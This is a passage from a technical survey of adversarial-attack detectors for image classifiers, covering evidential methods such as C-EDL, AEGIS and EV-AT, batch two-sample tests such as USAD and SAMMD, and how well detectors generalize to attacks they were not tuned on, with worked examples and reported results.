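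In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues conclude that evidential methods measure uncertainty poorly even when they work well in applications. They think these methods are better understood as out-of-distribution detectors. On that view, good detection results don't show that vacuity measures epistemic uncertainty.

### Why an attack can create evidence

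An evidential network computes its "evidence" from the pixels just as an ordinary network computes its logits, although the word suggests a count of similar training examples. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) claimed that evidential networks are more robust because they generate less evidence for adversarial examples. However, the training loss gives an attacker a reason to make the network generate more evidence for them.

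One common loss is −log(α_y/S), where y is the true class. With 90 units of evidence for the true class, the loss is 0.09. An attack that removes all the evidence raises the loss to 2.30, and one that moves the 90 units to a wrong class raises it to 4.61. Adding more evidence for the wrong class raises the loss without limit. An attack that maximizes this loss therefore tends to create strong evidence for a wrong class, which lowers vacuity.

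With ReLU, however, a gradient-based attack may stall before it gets that far. Pandey and colleagues prove that the gradient of the evidential loss is zero when a network outputs no evidence for any class. Their proof concerns training, but an attack's gradient passes through the same ReLU. If an attack removes the true class's evidence before any wrong class has gained some, its gradient becomes zero and the image keeps a vacuity of 1. This could explain some of the early optimism. The zero gradient would not stop an attacker who used a different loss or no gradients.

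*Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) acknowledges earlier work showing that evidential networks resist traditional attacks, but warns that specialised attacks might target the uncertainty estimate. Researchers tested Prior Networks, a related 2018 design that also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

### Reducing evidence when views conflict

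Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, propose a method called C-EDL that can be added to a trained evidential network. It relies on the same idea as Kalita and Singh's consistency score: harmless changes to an attacked image often change the network's output. The preprint *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives the method in detail:

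1. Transform the input in T ways that should not change its label, and compute the values αₖ for each of these views.
2. Measure how much each class's αₖ varies between views. For each class, divide the standard deviation by the mean, then average the results over all classes. The preprint calls this intra-class conflict, C_intra.
3. Measure how far the classes compete within each view. For every pair of classes, compute q = 2 · min² / (max · S), where min and max are the smaller and larger of their two α values. The conflict in that view is 1 − exp(−β Σ q²), and the average over the views is the inter-class conflict, C_inter. The setting β controls how quickly it rises.
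4. Combine the two measures into one score:

C = C_inter + C_intra − C_inter · C_intra − λ(C_inter − C_intra)²

5. Average each αₖ over the views and multiply it by exp(−δC), where δ sets the strength of the discount. Calculate vacuity, or another uncertainty score, from the reduced values.

The first three terms of C have the same form as the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs. The last term lowers the score when only one kind of conflict is high. The discount multiplies every αₖ by the same number, which makes the network less certain without changing the predicted probabilities.

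Suppose an attack produces 90 units of evidence for a wrong class, A, in the ten-class example. The next table shows the result with two views, β = 1, and λ = 0.5, as in the experiments. The two values of δ are only for illustration.

| First view | Second view | Conflict C | Vacuity after averaging | With discount, δ = 1 | With discount, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 units for A | 90 units for A | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.107 |
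| 90 units for A | 20 units for A | 0.138 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| 90 units for A | 90 units for B | 0.191 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.259 |

In the first row, the attack survives the transformation, so vacuity hardly changes and the detector accepts the image. In the second row, the transformation removes much of the false evidence, so averaging is enough to raise vacuity. In the third row, the two views support different classes but have the same total evidence, so averaging leaves vacuity at 0.1 and only the discount raises it.

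Even so, vacuity is lower in the third row than in the second. C_intra averages over all ten classes, and the evidence for eight of them never changes. The same contradiction would give a C_intra of 0.98 with two classes, 0.20 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. A value of δ that works on one dataset may therefore be too weak on another with more classes.

The rule also reduces αₖ = eₖ + 1 instead of only the evidence eₖ, so a strong discount can push S below K and vacuity above 1. This doesn't affect a detector that only compares the score with a threshold, but vacuity then no longer has its usual meaning.

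### How many attacked images C-EDL accepts

Each experiment used one dataset to train networks and a second as a source of unfamiliar images. The detector rejects an image if the network's uncertainty about it crosses a threshold, and coverage is the share of images it accepts. A good detector has high coverage of clean images and low coverage of attacked ones. The attack was PGD with an L2 budget that depended on the dataset. The results in the table are means over 10 runs, and the method labeled "average" is C-EDL without the discount.

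| Training and unfamiliar datasets | Clean accepted: original | Average | C-EDL | Attacked accepted: original | Average | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 96.6% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 52.2% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 95.4% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 92.7% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 7.8% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
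| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.3% | 60.5% | 54.7% | 20.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.3% | 59.5% | 53.2% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | 63.7% | 51.7% | 47.5% | 13.6% | 6.9% | 1.9% |

C-EDL accepts far fewer attacked images than the original network on every pair of datasets. But in the first four rows, averaging the views accounts for more than 90% of the improvement. Most attacked images probably lose false evidence when transformed, as in the second row of the worked example. The discount matters more for the flowers, where it lowers the share of attacked images accepted from 6.9% to 1.9%.

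The attacked images may be unfamiliar images altered to look familiar to the network. One of the preprint's illustrations shows such an attack on an image of clothing, against a network trained on digits. If the attacks in the table were of this kind, that would explain why the original network accepted 52.2% of attacked images in the first row and only 7.8% in the third, although the networks in both rows were trained on MNIST. The results would then measure how well C-EDL stops unfamiliar images from passing as familiar, rather than how well it detects digits that the network misclassifies after a small change.

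The preprint describes C-EDL's loss of clean coverage as marginal, but this is true only on MNIST. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, C-EDL rejects 45.3% of clean images, compared with 32.7% for the original network. The original network would also have accepted fewer attacked images with a stricter threshold, so the comparison overstates what C-EDL adds. In their conference slides, Barker and colleagues give one comparison that doesn't depend on a threshold. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images was 0.983 with C-EDL and 0.966 without it.

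Two of the seven competing methods offered a better balance than C-EDL on some datasets. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Smoothed EDL, which makes the network's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, accepted 3.3% of attacked images and 65.6% of clean ones. C-EDL accepted 2 percentage points fewer attacked images but also 11 points fewer clean ones. On the flower images, Relaxed EDL, a version of evidential learning with fewer fixed settings, beat C-EDL on both measures, accepting 1.3% of attacked images and 64.8% of clean ones.

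Another version of C-EDL uses dropout instead of transformations to produce the views. With MNIST and FashionMNIST, averaging the dropout passes left 38.8% of attacked images accepted, and the discount lowered this to 21.6%. The discount made a much larger difference than it did with transformed views, but the result was still worse than the 15.5% with transformations. The dropout version also rejected more clean images on all six pairs.

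C-EDL's advantage held across attack budgets and types. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0, the original network accepted nearly 70% of attacked images, while C-EDL accepted fewer than 20%. C-EDL accepted almost no images attacked with FGSM and very few with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white without using gradients. With MNIST and FashionMNIST, C-EDL accepted fewer attacked images than most competitors whether the threshold applied to total evidence, mutual information or differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is.

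The preprint proves that C never falls when either conflict measure rises, provided that both measures are between 0 and 1 and λ is at most 0.5. With a larger λ, the penalty for unequal measures can outweigh the added conflict, so a more suspicious input can receive a smaller discount.

C-EDL needs no retraining, but it replaces one pass through the network with T passes. The preprint calls the increase in inference time negligible. This is plausible if the hardware can process the views in parallel, but less plausible on the small devices that the preprint cites as a reason to use evidential networks.

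PGD, FGSM and salt-and-pepper noise do not take the conflict score into account. An attacker who knew about the score could optimize an image so that every view gave strong evidence for the same wrong class, as in the first row of the worked example. Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack suggests that this is a real risk, because it weakened their similar consistency score and still usually succeeded.

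### Learning evidence for each kind of attack

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses evidential learning to classify an input as clean or as one of five kinds of attack, instead of classifying the object in it. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, patches, functional attacks and geometric attacks. A patch changes a small region of the image by any amount. Functional attacks alter properties such as texture or material, and geometric attacks rotate, shift or warp the image. High vacuity should mean that an input doesn't resemble any of the six categories.

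AEGIS has three stages. The first is a discriminator, a type of network that normally learns to distinguish real images from generated ones but here learns to recognize the six categories directly. The second creates random variations of the image, with changes such as flips, blur and JPEG compression, and computes five scores from an ordinary classifier's responses. The third is an evidential network that produces the final classification from these scores.

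The five scores are entropy, two measures of how much the classifier's internal features change, and two measures of how often its label changes. Of the last two, the flip score is the share of variations whose label differs from the original image's, and prediction inconsistency is the share whose label differs from the most common one among the variations. If eight of ten variations keep the original label, both scores are 0.2. If eight agree on a new label, inconsistency is still 0.2, but the flip score is at least 0.8. The two scores differ only when the most common label is not the original one, which is a useful sign that varying the image has stopped an attack from working.

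On Tiny ImageNet, AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.921 and an accuracy of 90.7% across the six categories. Boughdiri and colleagues trained the detector on examples of every one of these categories, so the figures measure how well it recognizes familiar types of attack. They are not directly comparable with C-EDL's coverage, because C-EDL calculates its discount with a fixed rule and needs no labelled attacks to do so. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks of unknown types among the remaining risks.

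### Training the network to distrust wrong evidence

C-EDL corrects the evidence after the network has produced it. The alternative is to train the network so that it produces less false evidence to begin with. Evidential losses usually include a penalty for evidence on wrong classes:

total loss = −log(α_y/S) + λ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1))

Here α̃ contains the values αₖ after removing the true class's evidence. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the Dirichlet distribution for α̃ differs from the one for no evidence. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to the λ in C-EDL.

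In the ten-class example, the KL term is zero if all 90 units support the true class and 19.6 if they all support a wrong one. With λ = 1, the total loss for 90 units of wrong evidence is 24.3, compared with 2.3 for no evidence. Without the KL term, the losses would be 4.6 and 2.3. A large λ therefore pushes the network much more strongly to output no evidence when it would otherwise be wrong.

The penalty applies only to training images, so it doesn't guarantee high vacuity on attacked images. Pandey and colleagues say it is meant to promote high uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data. If it works as intended, it should help most against attacks that stop near a boundary, and less against those that go deep into the wrong class.

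Encouraging low evidence can also interfere with learning. A network learns nothing from a labeled example when it outputs no evidence for it, because the gradient vanishes. Pandey and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of an evidential network with ReLU on CIFAR-100 to this effect. It reached only about 36%, nearly 40% lower than an ordinary softmax network. They add a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class, so that the network can still learn from these examples.

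Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many versions of it in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* and found that several made networks more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their predictions by uncertainty. Such a network makes fewer mistakes, but a system that rejects uncertain predictions may miss more of the remaining mistakes.

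Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), changes the attack used in training. EV-AT uses PGD to look for the change to an image that most alters the logarithms of the values αₖ, rather than the change that most increases the classification loss. It then adjusts the weights to classify the clean image correctly and to make the logarithms for the clean and altered images more alike.

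Sournac and colleagues show why logarithms are useful here. They prove that if an attack changes no log αₖ by more than ρ, it can change S by a factor of at most e^(ρ) and any class's predicted probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For example, with 90 units of evidence for one of ten classes and ρ = 0.1, vacuity must stay between 0.090 and 0.111, and the leading class's probability cannot fall from 0.91 to below 0.745, so the attack cannot change the predicted class. They don't prove that training keeps ρ this small on new images.

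EV-AT is designed to reject only images that the network is likely to misclassify, rather than every attacked image. It rejects an image when predictive entropy exceeds a threshold. If an attack fails to change the label, the network should still accept the image with confidence. On CIFAR-10, Sournac and colleagues report that EV-AT balances accuracy and rejection quality better than earlier adversarial training methods, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. AutoAttack searches only for misclassifications, though, so this result doesn't show how the network would handle an attack that also kept predictive entropy below the threshold.

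## Does combining signals across a batch of inputs work better?

The detectors described so far judge one input at a time. If an attack changes a score only slightly, a single attacked input may look ordinary, but a group of them can reveal the change. Suppose an attack raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation. At a 5% false alarm rate, a threshold on single inputs catches about 13% of attacks. If the inputs are independent, a threshold on the average score catches about 47% of batches of 10 attacked inputs and 97% of batches of 50.

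### Detection as a two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. To detect attacks, the defender keeps a reference set of clean inputs and compares each batch of queries with it. A test statistic measures the difference between the two sets. Some difference will arise by chance, so the defender needs a threshold, which a permutation test provides:

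1. Compute the statistic for the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the shuffled groups. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
4. Flag the batch if at most 4 of the 100 shuffled values are as large as the original one.

If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the original split is statistically equivalent to a random split, so its value ranks among the top 5 of 101 at most 5% of the time. This limit on the false alarm rate holds for any statistic and requires no examples of attacks.

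However, it requires independent inputs. Consecutive frames from one camera resemble each other more than randomly chosen photographs do, so clean batches of them could raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that attacked inputs may also depend on each other, for example if an attacker makes several altered versions of one image. They replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers to allow for this dependence.

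The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the batch − 2 · average similarity between them

Earlier researchers had found that MMD failed to detect adversarial attacks. Gao and colleagues attributed this partly to a kernel that was too simple for images and had not been tuned. Their version, SAMMD, compares features from one of the classifier's last layers and tunes the kernel for high test power, the share of attacked batches it flags. It outperformed earlier tests against six attacks on batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images.

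A system may not be able to wait for 500 queries. Zhou and colleagues found that the power of an MMD test on such features fell from 91% with 100 attacked images to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

### Spread across inputs and instability under noise

MMD mainly compares the centres of two distributions. Zhou and colleagues released USAD in June 2026 to measure two other changes they expected attacks to cause. Both of its statistics use features from the classifier's last hidden layer.

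The variance discrepancy, or spread statistic, compares how widely the features vary across each set of images. With the Gaussian kernel that USAD uses, an image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread of a set is

V = 1 − average similarity between different images in the set

and the statistic is (V_reference − V_batch)². If the average similarity is 0.4 in the reference set and 0.7 in the batch, the spreads are 0.6 and 0.3, and the statistic is 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if the batch had a spread of 0.9. The test can therefore detect attacks that make features either more alike or more varied.

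The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, or noise statistic, compares how features respond to small random changes. For each image, the detector creates 200 copies with faint Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 1/255) and computes the covariance matrix of their features. This matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The detector then applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of to the images' features.

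Zhou and colleagues say that the spread statistic captures "global" uncertainty and the noise statistic "local" uncertainty. These do not correspond one-to-one to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. USAD therefore tests a combination of different signals, but not of those two uncertainties. Both statistics use a single fixed network, so neither measures disagreement between plausible models. The spread also depends on which images are in the batch. Fifty photographs of the same dog could have a low spread even if the network had no doubt about any of them. Sensitivity to noise can be high near a decision boundary whether an image is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

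Zhou and colleagues used synthetic data and a classifier with two input features and a straight decision boundary to show that the spread and noise statistics can respond to different changes. When they increased the spread of the queries without moving them closer to the boundary, the average spread statistic rose from 0.0035 to 0.218 and the noise statistic stayed at zero. When they moved the queries closer to the boundary without changing their spread, the noise statistic rose from zero to 1.64 and the spread statistic stayed near 0.003.

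USAD combines the two statistics by putting them in a vector s and calculating sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance without subtracting their averages on clean data. USAD estimates the covariance matrix Σ by repeatedly drawing two separate sets of clean images and computing both statistics for each pair. The weights therefore depend only on clean data and stay fixed while the permutation test sets the threshold.

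### What the combination adds

The main tests used a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Attacked batches contained only altered images. The next table gives the test power at ε = 4/255 under ordinary PGD and under an adaptive attack designed to also lower the detector's statistic.

| Statistic | 10 queries, PGD | 10, adaptive | 20, PGD | 20, adaptive | 50, PGD | 50, adaptive |
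|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.828 | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| Spread | 1.000 | 0.186 | 1.000 | 0.326 | 1.000 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Against ordinary PGD, the spread statistic alone detects every attacked batch with 10 queries, so adding the noise statistic brings no benefit. With the same number of queries, SAMMD detects only 29.2% of attacked batches. The best of three tests that combine MMD kernels detects 75.2%, though Zhou and colleagues limited each of these tests to two kernels to match the number of statistics in USAD.

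Under the adaptive attack, the spread statistic's power falls from 1.000 to 0.186, while the noise statistic's falls only from 0.486 to 0.388. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can hide a change in spread more easily than instability under noise without weakening the attack. USAD's power is 0.818, which is 0.430 higher than the better single statistic's. If the two tests were independent, flagging a batch whenever either raised an alarm would catch only about 50% of adversarial batches, with up to twice the false alarm rate of a single test.

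But each of the three adaptive results comes from a different attack, one that targeted the statistic under test. The results therefore measure how hard each detector is to evade, not how the three perform on the same images. The attacks may also have put different weight on evasion, because each maximized the total classification loss minus the detector's statistic, with no setting to balance the two. The spread statistic cannot exceed 1, whereas multiplying by Σ⁻¹ can make USAD's statistic much larger.

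These attacks used only five steps. Zhou and colleagues also adapted the CW attack to evade the detectors and ran it for 200 steps. With batches of 50, the noise statistic detected 41.5% of attacked batches and USAD detected 44.8%, so combining added only about 3 percentage points. They did not report the spread statistic alone. Power may be lower here because this attack made much smaller changes, rather than because it ran for more steps. The changes had an average L2 norm of 0.072, about a twelfth of the largest possible under a max-norm budget of 4/255 if both figures use the same pixel scale.

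Stronger attacks on batch detectors already exist. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes one that makes attacked images follow the same distribution as clean ones in all of a network's layers at once. It targets every layer because images that look normal in one can look unusual in another. An attack that makes the last hidden layer's features look normal could leave the spread statistic with little to detect. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for their adaptive test, but their attack targets only USAD's statistics.

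The benefit of combining signals is clearer when we compare different networks. The next table gives the test power for ordinary PGD with batches of 50. WideResNet-28 is a wider variant of ResNet, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

| Training data and network | ε | Noise | Spread | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1/255 | 0.251 | 0.653 | 0.663 |
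| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 4/255 | 0.937 | 0.321 | 0.959 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 0.755 | 0.335 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 1/255 | 1.000 | 0.495 | 1.000 |

The spread statistic is better on ResNet-18, but the noise statistic is much better on the other three networks. USAD improves on the better statistic by at most 0.058 in these examples. Its larger benefit is that the defender does not have to know in advance which statistic will work. Combining the statistics can also help when they are about equally informative. Against AutoAttack on ResNet-50 at ε = 1/255, their powers were 0.569 and 0.577, and USAD's was 0.748.

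### When most of the batch is clean

Real batches are likely to mix attacked and clean inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested such batches on CIFAR-10, with 50 inputs in each, again using PGD at ε = 4/255. The last column is for batches with no attacked inputs, so it gives the false alarm rate.

| Share of clean inputs | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
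| Spread | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |

With 80% clean inputs, a batch contains only 10 attacked images. The spread statistic alone still detects 77.8% of these batches, but USAD detects only 35.0%.

The likely reason is that the noise statistic is no longer useful. It flags 6.6% of the mixed batches and 5.6% of the clean ones, so including it mostly adds random variation. The combined threshold must allow for this variation, so it takes a larger change in spread to raise an alarm. USAD cannot correct for this by giving the noise statistic less weight, because it sets its weights on clean data, which do not show which statistic an attack will affect.

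Random variation may not explain the whole loss. If the two statistics were independent and normally distributed, adding one with no signal would lower the power from 0.778 to about 0.68, not to 0.350. Another possible cause is the kernel bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls as features move apart. USAD used a bandwidth more than three times as large as the separate tests did.

The bandwidth could matter more for mixed batches because of how mixing affects spread. If a share η of the batch is attacked, Zhou and colleagues show that

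V_batch = (1 − η) · V_clean + η · V_attacked + η(1 − η) · MMD²

where MMD² is the squared discrepancy between clean and attacked images. The final term always increases the spread, because a batch containing two distinct groups is more varied. If attacked images are more alike than clean ones, the two effects partly cancel, and the bandwidth affects how completely they do so. Changing it by a factor of 16 made almost no difference to any of USAD's tests in another experiment, but that experiment did not vary the share of clean images. Repeating the mixture test with the same bandwidth for every statistic would show how much of the loss comes from combining.

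Larger batches help, but power stays low when only a small share of the batch is attacked. In another test, with ε = 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images, USAD's power rose from 0.650 with 50 queries to 0.961 with 1,000 when 10% of each batch was attacked. With 5% attacked, it rose from 0.150 to 0.396, and with 1% attacked, it was only 0.067 at 1,000 queries.

The size of the reference set partly explains this. Zhou and colleagues show that the test's power depends on the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the number of queries. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size is 33 for 50 queries and 91 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. If the share of attacked inputs halves, the test needs about four times the effective sample size to keep the same power. A defender who wants to detect rarer attacks therefore needs a larger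 reference set as well as more queries.

### Weights, a third statistic and other attacks

To test the weighting, Zhou and colleagues compared USAD with an equal-weight sum. For the sum, they divided each statistic by its standard deviation on clean data and added the results. The table gives the power against PGD on CIFAR-10, with 100 reference images and 50 attacked queries.

| Statistic | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 3/255 |
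|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.313 |
| Spread | 0.769 | 0.777 | 1.000 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.752 | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 0.797 | 0.779 | 1.000 |

USAD beats the equal-weight sum by 0.045 at the smallest budget and 0.024 at the next. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to USAD accounting for the correlation between the statistics. But USAD also squares the statistics, while the sum does not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accounting for correlation. Comparing USAD with a version that ignores the correlation would isolate it.

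At both of the smaller budgets, USAD is only slightly better than the spread statistic alone, and the equal-weight sum is worse. In the main results, however, USAD had a power of 0.925 at ε = 2/255, compared with 0.687 for the spread statistic. The two experiments may have used reference sets of different sizes, which could explain the discrepancy. Either way, the gain from combining signals can almost disappear under a slightly different setup.

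Adding MMD as a third statistic made detection worse at small attack budgets. In a separate set of runs, it lowered USAD's power from 0.769 to 0.611 at ε = 1/255 and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255. At larger budgets, USAD detected every attacked batch with or without MMD. MMD contributed little signal here, but it would be useful against an attack that moved the centre of the features without changing their spread or response to noise.

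The results also hold for other limits on an attack. Under an L2 limit, USAD and the noise statistic detected nearly every batch at budgets of 64/255 and above. Under an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the changes to all pixels, the noise statistic had a power of 0.231 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.977 for the spread statistic. The spread statistic and USAD also detected nearly all batches in which the attack changed 10 to 100 pixels per image.

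### Harmless changes in the data

A two-sample test detects differences between distributions, whatever their cause. New cameras, different lighting or a change in the mix of objects could raise an alarm if they affect the features' spread or response to noise. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only if clean queries follow the same distribution as the reference set.

Zhou and colleagues tested a mild shift with batches of clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The noise statistic flagged 7.8% of these batches and the spread statistic 9.8%, compared with the intended 5%. Both still detected every batch attacked with PGD at ε = 4/255 and separated attacked batches from harmless ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.9996 and 1.0000. When they raised the thresholds so that each statistic flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, both statistics still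 detected more than 99% of the attacked ones.

A defender could therefore choose a threshold that tolerates small natural changes. But this requires examples of the expected changes, and a new kind of shift could still cause many false alarms. The experiment tested the two statistics separately, so it does not give a false alarm rate for USAD itself.

### Using a batch alarm

A defender can respond to a batch alarm without knowing which inputs are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing down the source of the queries, turning on more resource-intensive defences, or having a person inspect the traffic. Batch tests also work for checking training data before use, when no individual input needs an immediate answer. Gao and colleagues recommend SAMMD for this.

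A batch alarm may come too late for a system that must judge each input as it arrives, because the system has to either answer the first queries before the batch is full or make users wait. An attacker who needs only one misclassification could also hide a single attacked image among ordinary traffic. That image would make up 2% of a batch of 50, and at that share USAD's power was 0.050, no better than its false alarm rate.

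Rejecting every input in a flagged batch would discard many clean ones. In a batch of 50 that is 80% clean, it would discard 40 clean inputs to stop 10 attacked ones. Batch testing also doesn't reduce the number of clean inputs lost to false alarms. Out of 1,000 clean inputs, a detector that tests them one at a time with a 5% false alarm rate rejects 50 on average. A batch test with the same false alarm rate divides them into 20 batches of 50 and flags one batch on average, so it also rejects 50.

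Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Stone, Two Birds* that discarding flagged inputs loses useful information, and they propose a two-part defence to avoid this. They also show theoretically that bringing the distribution of attacked inputs closer to that of clean inputs can reduce a classifier's expected loss on the attacked inputs.

USAD's statistics can help locate the attacked inputs, because each statistic is a sum of contributions from individual inputs. The images that contribute most to the spread statistic are those least similar to the rest if the batch is more varied than the reference set, and those most similar to the rest if it is less varied. A system could inspect the largest contributors first, but the guarantee on false alarms applies to the batch, not to this ranking.

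Zhou and colleagues also suggest passing a flagged batch to a detector that judges single images. That detector would need to withstand adaptive attacks too. PFD, a recent detector of this kind, caught none of the attacked images in their 200-step test when they adapted the attack to evade it.

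## Do combined detectors catch attacks they were not tuned on?

Papers use phrases like "unseen attack" and "generalization" for tests that vary a lot in difficulty. They differ in what changes between tuning a detector and testing it:

1. The images change, but the attack and its settings stay the same. A detector that fails here has overfitted its tuning images.
2. The attack's settings change, most often its perturbation budget.
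3. The attack algorithm changes, for example from FGSM to DeepFool.
4. The attacker knows how the detector works and designs the attack to evade it.

A detector that passes one test can fail another, even when only the attack's settings change. In Feng and colleagues' re-evaluation, running the attack for 40 steps instead of 10 made a dropout detector reject more clean images while keeping attacked ones.

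The second and third tests are hard to distinguish for algorithms as similar as BIM and PGD. Uncertainty scores depend more on where an attack ends than on which algorithm it uses. The harder test is to tune a detector on attacks that stop near the decision boundary, such as DeepFool and CW, and apply it to attacks that continue far past it, such as BIM-B and PGD, or the reverse.

### What designers used for tuning

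Designers can tune a detector on clean data alone, on one attack or on several. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test with weights fitted on one attack. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) and *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) report the same kind of test for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to combine several finished detectors, each trained on a different attack, and *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024)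 develops it further.

| Detector | Data used for tuning | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| USAD | Clean inputs, for both weights and threshold | Many, including adaptive attacks |
| C-EDL | None for the discount, which follows a fixed rule | PGD, FGSM, salt-and-pepper noise |
| Lee and colleagues | Clean images for the scores, FGSM for the weights | BIM, DeepFool, CW |
| Maag and Fischer | Clean images, with or without one iterative FGSM attack | Other budgets and algorithms |
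| Maag and colleagues | Clean images, with or without one single-step FGSM attack | Other budgets and algorithms |
| Granese and colleagues | PGD with four loss functions, one for each detector | Other budgets, norms and algorithms, and adaptive attacks |
| Feinman and colleagues | All the attacks (paper) or one at a time (code) | The same attacks |
| Tuna and colleagues | BIM for the closeness score, apparently each tested attack for the regression | The same attacks |
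| AEGIS | Five kinds of attack | The same five kinds |

The choice of threshold also matters, because one chosen to catch 95% of FGSM images may catch far fewer images from another attack. A threshold set on clean inputs has the same false alarm rate whatever the attack.

USAD and C-EDL come closest to treating every attack as unseen. But researchers usually choose scores and settings after studying how known attacks behave, so even a detector tuned on clean data can be better at detecting those attacks than new ones.

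### Weights fitted on FGSM alone

Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score of an image's features at several layers of the network and combined the scores with logistic regression. In one test, they fitted the weights on FGSM and tested the detector on BIM, DeepFool and CW. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against BIM stayed above 0.95, but it dropped more against DeepFool on one of the two networks.

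These scores measure distance from the training data, so the result may not carry over to a detector that uses uncertainty. An attacked image can lie far from the training data whether or not the network is confident about it. But weights tuned on attacks that raise uncertainty are wrong for attacks that lower it.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the test with Feinman and colleagues' detector, which combines a density score with dropout variance. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against BIM was above 0.8 when they fitted the weights on BIM and below 0.2 when they fitted them on FGSM. This is probably because FGSM usually raises the variance on CIFAR-10, while BIM-B rarely does. A regression fitted on FGSM would treat high variance as a sign of attack, and so score most BIM images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones. Density usually falls under both attacks, so it should have reduced this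 error, but its weight was evidently too small.

### Tests on segmented street scenes

Maag and Fischer computed three uncertainty measures for each pixel: the entropy, one minus the highest class probability, and a measure of the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Their features were the average of each measure over the image and the average probability of each class, which makes 22 features for 19 classes. The features all come from a single pass through an ordinary network, so they cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The results therefore concern combinations of uncertainty scores in general.

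Some of the classifiers used only clean images. One flagged high average entropy. Another fitted an ellipse around the clean feature vectors, similar to using the Mahalanobis distance. A third, a one-class support vector machine, learned a more flexible boundary. CrossA, the supervised classifier, was a logistic regression that also used attacked images. The attack was an iterative version of FGSM that pushed every pixel's prediction towards its least likely class, with a budget of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Maag and Fischer chose a weak attack hoping that the regression would learn to recognize subtle changes.

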